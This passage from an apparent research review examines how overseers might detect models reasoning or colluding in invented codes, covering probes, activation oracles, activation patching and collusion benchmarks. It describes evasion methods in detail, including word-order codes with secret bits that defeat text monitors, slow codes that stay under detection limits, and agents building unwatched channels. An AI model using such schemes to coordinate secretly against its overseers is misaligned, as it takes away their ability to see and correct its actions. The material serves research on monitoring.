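A model could work out x₃·x₄ and x₄ + 1 first and get the right s₄ without ever computing s₃. A probe for s₃ would then find nothing, even though the model did the full calculation. An invented code makes this problem worse, because its steps need not be the ones a person would choose. The logit lens also had a target in this experiment because every value was a number with its own token, which may not be true of an invented code.

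In the shortest chains, s₂ was readable at all six vectors, but the model may not have used it at every one. Liang and Pan gave the model a wrong x₂ and then restored the correct activations at one position at a time, a method called activation patching. Restoring them just before the first vector, after the second layer, recovered every answer. Restoring them at the first vector recovered about 80% of answers, and at the second about 70% in the earlier layers. Restoring them at the third vector or any later one recovered none.

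In another test, the answer could read from only one of these positions, and any one of the first four vectors was enough to recover most of the accuracy. So the third and fourth vectors can supply s₂, though correcting one of them alone didn't help, presumably because the answer still picked up the wrong value from the earlier ones. Neither test gave evidence that the answer depends on the value a probe can read from the fifth or sixth vector.

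### Monitoring without a translation

A developer may be able to raise an alarm without decoding the steps. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) asked whether a monitor could tell when a model had relied on a hint. They ran each question with and without a hint such as "I think the answer is 1020", and counted the model as relying on the hint if it switched to the hinted answer. Like the armed state, reliance can be labelled without decoding the steps.

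The models had one billion parameters and reasoned either in text or in vectors. Those that reasoned in vectors used either CODI or SIM-CoT, which adds a decoder trained to turn each vector back into a written step. Because several models mostly ignored hints, the researchers first fine-tuned all the models to use hints.

In most conditions, the best monitor was a probe on the activations at the answer, after the reasoning had finished. In maths, the logit lens turned the reasoning vectors into tokens, many of them numbers from the calculation, and a text classifier could do about as well on these tokens as on written reasoning. This didn't help in question answering, where the lens returned mostly unreadable fragments and SIM-CoT's decoder began every step with "People".

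Ferreira and colleagues cite earlier findings that models like these answer common-sense questions just as well with the vectors removed. The vectors may therefore have contained little reasoning to translate, so the result above doesn't show that the models do common-sense reasoning without words.

The answer probes also lost more accuracy on new datasets when the model reasoned in vectors. The table gives their AUROC on these datasets, with the change from the original dataset in brackets.

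| Form of reasoning | New maths problems | New common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.91 (0.00) | 0.76 (−0.05) |
| CODI vectors | 0.87 (−0.03) | 0.74 (−0.17) |
| SIM-CoT vectors | 0.85 (−0.05) | 0.53 (−0.25) |

A score of 0.53 is worse than the 0.63 from checking whether the answer matched the hint. SIM-CoT had the closer supervision in English, but this did not make its vectors easier to monitor. The study does not show whether any of these probes would still work after reinforcement learning.

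### Asking another model what the activations mean

Each of these probes answers a question chosen in advance. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer open questions about activations, such as "What is this person's favourite food?" An oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model it examines and takes that model's activations as part of its input.

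The question contains one placeholder token for each activation vector v. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers replace the placeholder's own vector h with

h + |h| · v / |v|,

where |h| is the length of h. The formula stretches or shrinks v to the length of h before adding it, so vectors from different sources have the same strength. The oracle then processes the question as usual and writes its answer.

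Training used about a million examples. Some were questions about the instructions a model had received, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether it was positive. In the rest, the oracles had to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. All the activations came from the original model, but the oracles also worked to some extent on fine-tuned versions of it.

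In one test, each of twenty models had learned to give clues to a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. In another, the model received hidden instructions in Base64, and the oracle recovered them 59% of the time, compared with 52%. On three of four auditing tasks, the oracles matched or beat every other method, including those that only prompted the model.

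An oracle has a clear advantage over the logit lens for an unfamiliar concept because it can use a whole phrase. It could in principle describe the delivery symbol in the sentence that opened this section. But its training questions were about ordinary text and had ordinary English answers, so it was not trained to describe a concept that another model had developed. On the coin model, it might continue the sequence of letters, as its prediction task trained it to do, which would reproduce the code without translating it.

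Karvonen and colleagues also warn that their oracles are often wrong and give an answer even when they have little evidence. The experimenter can check an answer about a secret word, but with an invented code, a fluent wrong answer might look as good as a right one.

Retraining an oracle on the model under suspicion would seem the obvious improvement, but it can make matters worse. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned models to hide one of five words and trained oracles on their activations. In the clearest case, where the models gave hints and their fine-tuning data contained nothing else, the results were:

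| Oracle's training activations | Named the exact word | Named it or something close |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| Model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| Model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

A linear probe could still find the word in the oracle's own activations, so the oracle had received the information but failed to report it. The gap was smaller for models trained to refuse questions about the secret, but training on the same word gave no reliable advantage for those models either.

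A likely reason is that the hidden word left a trace throughout the training activations but was hardly ever the right answer to a training question, so ignoring it would have been a good strategy. A model that always reasons in its own code would create the same conditions for an oracle trained on it. Unlike a refitted probe, an oracle retrained without questions about the code has no labels for it, so it seems wise to keep an oracle trained on the original model for comparison. The 94% result may not carry over to other setups, since the oracle in the earlier secret-word test scored only 21% on a different model with different prompts.

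### What a model can put into words

Both oracles and lenses produce words, so they depend on the model's internal activity having a form close to language. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a model's activity has that form, mostly in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The method extends the logit lens. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the vector h would change the final-layer vectors at the same token and later ones. They average this effect over a thousand prompts to get a matrix J, and convert J·h into a score for every token. The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves h unchanged. The highest-scoring tokens are words that h makes the model more likely to write, now or later. The paper calls a combination of a few such word directions, typically no more than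 25, the J-space part of an activation.

The J-space part never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the activations, but the model relies on it to report what it is thinking. The researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then swapped its choice for another. Swapping only the J-space part of the two concepts put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping everything else, which held about 93% of the variation, did so in 5%.

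The model also uses the J-space to reason in several steps. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the same research, reports that multi-step reasoning fell to near zero when the researchers removed the J-space, but the model still wrote fluently and picked facts out of passages about as well as before.

This is fairly good news for reading a new code. A model that has to work out each symbol deliberately would probably have the steps in its J-space, where they could be read as words even if the text was unreadable. With practice, though, the model might stop using the J-space for this. The paper has an example in line wrapping. To break a line at the right width, a model must track how many characters the line has, but when it was only continuing a passage, no numbers appeared in the J-space. Changing any values in the forties there to values in the sixties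 did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the count, numbers did appear, and the same change moved the answer from 46 to 65.

So information that a model uses without words may still become readable if someone asks the model about it. An investigator could stop the coin model after an "R", ask it which side is up, and read the J-space before it answers. This might fail if the model has never learned to connect its symbol with the question. Even if it worked, the reading would show what the model can work out when asked, which may differ from what it was computing before the interruption.

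The method has trouble with the kind of concept an invented code might use. It finds directions for single tokens, although the researchers describe extensions to longer phrases. Swapping small numbers worked poorly in one set of tests, and the researchers could not tell whether the model calculates with numbers outside the J-space or represents them in a form that doesn't match the number words. The delivery symbol would leave the same doubt. If someone recalculated J on coded transcripts, the lens might well return the code's own letters, which are also in the vocabulary.

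### Checking a reading when there is no plaintext

Fang and Marks could grade their reconstructions against the true English reasoning. An invented code has no English original, so researchers have to judge a reading of it by whether its predictions are correct.

The investigator first writes down what each activation is supposed to mean, then uses this reading to predict the model's next step on new inputs. If there are two possible steps, random guessing has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten predictions in a row right. But an investigator who tries a thousand readings should expect about one to pass by luck, so the final test needs examples that were not used to choose the reading.

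Good predictions can come from a pattern that merely accompanies the reasoning, so the next test is to alter the activation and check whether the model's answer changes as the reading implies. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the middle layers, and replacing its direction with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps succeeded on 70% of 50 similar prompts.

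They also checked whether the spider direction contained some of the answer "8". If it had, swapping the animals and swapping the answers should have worked at the same depth. The animal swap took effect earlier, by about 17% of the model's layers, so the model seems to find the animal first and then use it to get the number.

An unnamed concept has no word direction to swap, but the investigator can build a direction from the reading itself. For the coin model, this would be the average activation where the reading is heads minus the average where it is tails. Suppose the model is about to write "S, S, R", where "S" means that the side hasn't changed. Using this direction to reverse the side just before the first "S" should leave both "S"s in place and change the "R" to "L". If the direction controlled only the next letter, the first "S" would change instead. A random change of the same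 size should have neither effect.

This tests the meaning that the investigator has assigned to the activations, whereas error injection changes a symbol in the written text. The test is more convincing if one change has the right effect on several tasks. Replacing "France" with "China" in the J-space changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength.

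A failed swap therefore doesn't prove a reading wrong. The model may hold a second copy of the value, as the chains of sums suggest, or it may represent the value correctly without using it for the task. For a passage in Spanish, the researchers could read "Spanish" in every task. Swapping it for "French" changed which language the model named, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to.

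Even a reading that passes every test may not show which name belongs to which value. If someone swapped "heads" and "tails" throughout a reading of the coin code, it would predict exactly the same letters. The swap can be detected only because the task ends with an answer in English. An agent's actions could serve the same purpose. If changing one value makes the agent send an email and changing another makes it delete a file, the investigator knows something about what each value is for, even if no word exists for it.

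## Can probes find a code shared between copies of a model?

An agent's actions can help show what an unknown symbol means, and a code shared by two agents always leads to an action or a reply. When one copy of a model writes to another in code, the receiver has to decode the message before it can act on it. An overseer with full access can therefore inspect both the sender's activations while it chooses its words and the receiver's activations after it has read them.

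If the two instances are copies with the same weights, they may not need to exchange a key, because a convention that one copy would use by default is probably one the other would use too. The shared weights also help the overseer. A probe fitted on one copy should work on the other, and a third copy could serve as a decoder, as long as the convention comes from the weights and not from a private conversation.

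### Agreeing without talking

In *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) defined secret collusion as agents coordinating against their designer's rules through messages that look innocent. They also tested whether two copies of GPT-4 could settle on the same encoding without communicating. The copies agreed on a simple scheme about 56% of the time, on a complex one 16% of the time, and on Python code for encoding and decoding 22% of the time. When pairs had to coordinate through altered text while an overseer monitored them, they succeeded in about 26% of attempts. These models are old, and the rates rose with model ability, so current models may well do better. The models were responding to prompts, so these figures don't show that training would produce a shared code.

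The paper gives a reason why it might. Suppose an agent's objective is g + h, where g measures success at the task and h falls when the overseer catches the agent breaking a rule. If g is 1 for honest work and 3 for collusion, and getting caught lowers h by 5, then honest work scores 1, open collusion scores −2 and secret collusion scores highest, at 3. A penalty on the chain of thought puts the same kind of pressure on a single model.

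An overseer could reword every message before delivering it. Motwani and colleagues prove that even ideal paraphrasing can leave room for hidden information, up to the amount of uncertainty about what the visible message will mean. For example, if an agent could equally well open with any of eight topics, its choice can carry three bits that survive rewording, because the topic stays the same.

In *Hidden in Plain Text* (2024), Mathew and colleagues studied whether models learn to send hidden messages in training, not just whether they can send them. According to Ghanem's *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026), they showed that hidden messaging can emerge from badly specified rewards and survive paraphrasing. This is the closest result in this literature to an invented code shared between agents. Rose, Cullen and colleagues cite the same result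 in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* and describe the codes as simple.

They also cite later work in which agents with coding tools and shared resources used provably secure steganography. Because a tool does the encoding, a probe for encoding might find nothing in the sender, as happened with the delegated encodings in *MIRAGE*. Agents may not need a code at all if they can find an unwatched channel. In the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents built such a channel by exploiting a flaw in a package manager.

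### Approve or reject

Suppose two copies of a model, A and B, check invoices. A reads each invoice and sends B a comment, and B decides whether to pay. In their code, "The amount and the date match" means approve and "The date and the amount match" means reject. Both sentences are true of every invoice, so a reader who doesn't know the code learns nothing from the word order.

In a harder version, A and B also share a secret list of random bits. They use each bit only once, to decide whether to reverse the code for a comment.

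| Monitor | Plain code | Code with secret bits |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on A | A's verdict, and perhaps the act of encoding | The same |
| Probe on B | The verdict B recovers, and whether word order changes it | The same |
| Text monitor with one comment | Nothing | Nothing |
| Text monitor with many comments and decisions | A link between word order and decision | Nothing |

A must decide on its verdict before it writes "amount" or "date", so a probe might read the verdict at the word "The". That would not show that A is passing the verdict on, because an honest reviewer also forms an opinion of the invoice. A probe for encoding might fire if A deliberately works out which word to put first, but it may not fire if A has practised the code enough to use it without deliberating.

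The overseer can run a cleaner test on B. The overseer trains a probe to predict B's decision from its activations at the end of A's comment, before B writes anything, then swaps the two nouns and runs B again. The probe's score should reverse if B uses the code and hardly change if it doesn't. B's decisions provide the labels, but someone still has to think of swapping the nouns.

The text monitor can look for the same link across many invoices. The more features of the text it checks, the more comments it needs to rule out a match by chance, as with guessed readings of an invented code.

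The secret bits make this comparison useless, because word order no longer predicts the decision, however many comments the monitor collects. B still has to combine the word order with the secret bit to get the verdict, and after that a linear probe may be able to read the verdict. Swapping the nouns still reverses it. Identical weights alone can't keep the list of bits secret, because an overseer with the weights could in principle derive whatever the copies derive from them. A and B would need a private channel or a shared memory.

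### Card counting at a watched table

Rose and colleagues tested probes on agents that pass coded messages, but the probes are meant to detect collusion in general, not to read the messages. Their benchmark, NARCBench, starts with 50 committee scenarios from 17 fields, in which four agents vote on two options. In half of the runs, two of the agents first plan in a private channel and then steer the public discussion towards the worse option.

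The researchers trained a linear probe to separate colluders from honest agents, using activations from several middle layers at the last token of each public message. Without retraining it, they then tested the probe on six other kinds of task, such as sabotaging a code review or promoting a stock. They also tested it on blackjack, where an agent that counts cards tells a partner through table talk when to bet heavily. Each of the 20 colluding pairs made up a new signalling scheme in private.

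The probe gives one score per agent, so the researchers needed a way to judge the whole group. The table shows three of their five methods. Each cell gives the average AUROC on the other tasks, then the AUROC on blackjack.

| Model | Highest agent score | Top two scores minus the other two | Similarity of the agents' activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.84 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 0.99 | 0.48 / 1.00 |
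| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.92 / 0.99 | 0.73 / 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.84 / 0.98 | 0.69 / 0.87 | 0.58 / 0.76 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.56 / 0.74 | 0.65 / 0.40 | 0.72 / 0.99 |

For every model, some method reached at least 0.99 on blackjack, but no single method worked for every model, and a developer would have to choose one before seeing the results. Claude models that read only the transcripts could not distinguish the colluding games from the honest ones. When the researchers showed Claude Sonnet examples from the committee data, it caught 11 of 20.

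With Llama and a 1% false-alarm rate, the best method caught all of the collusion in blackjack and 38% of it on the other tasks. The blackjack result is weak evidence of performance at a 1% rate, because with only 20 honest games, a single false alarm makes the rate 5%.

The agents made up their own signals, but they did so because their instructions told them to collude, and the scheme stayed in their context. For a probe, these codes are therefore much closer to prompted codes than to codes learned in training. The similarity method relies on the researchers' argument that encoding and decoding change how agents process the same text, but different instructions would also make the colluders' activations less like those of the honest players.

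### Agents that refuse

In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman tested how much of this success comes from the instruction. A probe trained by the NARCBench recipe scored 0.46, about chance, at separating colluders from agents that had refused the same instruction.

A probe trained with refusers among its negative examples scored 1.00. Its score fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction and private messages from the context and reran the same public messages through the model. The unfamiliar inputs could explain some of the drop. However, a probe fitted on agents that had all received the same prompt and chosen whether to join still scored 0.73. That probe seems to detect something about the decision, but even its best version caught only 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

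The study's agents with a fine-tuned collusive goal come closer to a learned code. The probes separated these agents' runs from honest runs very well, with an AUROC of 0.995 for the probe trained on refusers. That probe was much less useful as an alarm because, at its original threshold, it flagged every run with the fine-tuned goal but also 21% of runs in which the agents had learned from honest replies and 28% of runs with the original model. The probe for free choices raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the runs with the fine-tuned goal. A developer could reset the first probe's threshold using honest runs, but these would have to come from a comparable model.

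Collusion was even harder to detect when nobody had asked for it. In a task used by Rose and colleagues, two agents must accept or reject each other's work, but a bug keeps them from sending enough of it to check. At least one agent colluded, by the researchers' criteria, in 229 of 480 rounds, and an agent put the collusion into words in only two of those. Three of the five methods scored between 0.49 and 0.51. The best method, which uses the full activation vectors of all the agents as well as their probe scores, scored 0.73. The researchers acknowledge that some of these agents may have judged badly rather than colluded.

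Mohsin and Rahman tested their probe on published episodes of emergent collusion, where it scored 0.50. A classifier that counts words scored 0.89 on the same episodes, because the agents colluded openly. Neither test involved a code or training towards collusion, and neither study tried its probes on agents like those of Mathew and colleagues. Such a test looks feasible, because an experimenter who chooses the secret that the agents must pass already has the labels for a probe on the receiver.

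### What a second reading adds

Suppose each colluder's score averages two standard deviations above the honest mean. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a single score then detects a colluder 37% of the time, as in the earlier example of a weaker signal. If the overseer knows which two agents to watch and the errors in their scores are independent, averaging the two scores reduces the standard deviation by 29% and raises recall to 69%.

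The overseer usually doesn't know which two agents are colluding. Four agents form six pairs, and dividing the 1% among them lowers the chance of flagging the right pair to about 46%. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, and the chance drops to about 4%. Something similar happened in NARCBench when the researchers went from four agents to eight but kept two colluders. With Qwen3-32B, the highest-score method stayed at 1.00 on blackjack but fell from 0.84 to 0.51 on the other tasks.

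Errors are also unlikely to be independent when copies of one model read the same conversation. A strange topic could raise every score at once, and averaging would not remove the shift. Subtracting the other agents' average would. Mohsin and Rahman use a version of this that doesn't require the number of colluders. For every possible group C, they compute

(mean score in C − mean score outside C) / √(1/|C| + 1/|rest|),

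where |C| and |rest| are the numbers of agents inside and outside the group, and take the group with the largest value. With scores of 2.1, 1.9, 0.1 and −0.1, the top agent alone gives 1.27, the top two give 2.0 and the top three give 1.27, so the method names two suspects. It named the colluders almost perfectly in their committee task, but mostly because those agents held the instruction.

The overseer can also combine scores from several rounds, which matters for a code that carries only a bit or two per message. In each round, the overseer calculates how much more likely the scores are under collusion than under honest behaviour, and multiplies these ratios together. If the overseer raises the alarm when the product reaches 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the agents run. If each round's scores were twice as likely under collusion, the product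 would pass 100 after seven rounds. Rose and colleagues set out this method but left large-scale testing for later. The 1% limit depends on knowing how honest agents score, and Mohsin and Rahman found that new wording in the prompts alone raised the scores of honest agents with private instructions.

With a sender, A, and a receiver, B, the overseer can check whether the verdict in A's activations before it writes matches the verdict in B's activations after it reads. A match alone could mean that both read the same obviously bad invoice, but it becomes suspicious when only A has the information and the visible comment doesn't contain it.

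### When the other agent belongs to someone else

All of this assumes access to every agent. Ghanem considers a procurement platform where competing firms' agents submit bids and some of them secretly agree on who wins each round. No firm can inspect the weights, activations or private prompts of another firm's agents. A monitor has at most their messages, tool calls and timing.

Ghanem proposes a detector that combines five signals. The main one is whether an agent's messages predict outcomes across repeated runs, as word order predicted B's decisions. A second test shuffles the agents' identities and checks whether the true assignment stands out. The other three look for unusual word statistics, timing and patterns of tool use. The design also includes an opponent that keeps changing its code to escape the detector. The paper's results are labelled as placeholders, so there is no evidence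 yet of how well the detector works.

The theory behind it sets a limit on any monitor of this kind. Let ε be the divergence per round between the traces of honest and colluding agents, measured in natural-log units. Over T independent rounds, a standard inequality gives

recall − false-alarm rate ≤ √(Tε/2).

If ε is 0.0001, then after 100 rounds the right-hand side is 0.07, and a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate can catch at most 8% of cases. After 5,000 rounds the limit rises to 51%. Colluders can lower ε by sending fewer hidden bits per round, so a slow code could stay hidden for a long time.

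An overseer who controls one of the two agents is in a better position, but what it can test depends on which one. The noun-swapping test needs only the activations of B, the receiver, so a firm that runs B can use the test on messages from an agent it can't inspect. A firm that runs only the sender can look for a plan to encode information, but can't check whether the other agent decodes it. If the other agent runs on an open-weight model, the firm could feed the messages to its own copy of the model, although that copy would lack the agent's private prompt and any secret bits in it.

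The company that hosts the models may have more access than either firm. Rose and colleagues point out that a provider can run probes on its own models even when its customers can't. If competing bidders rent the same model, both sets of activations are on the provider's machines.
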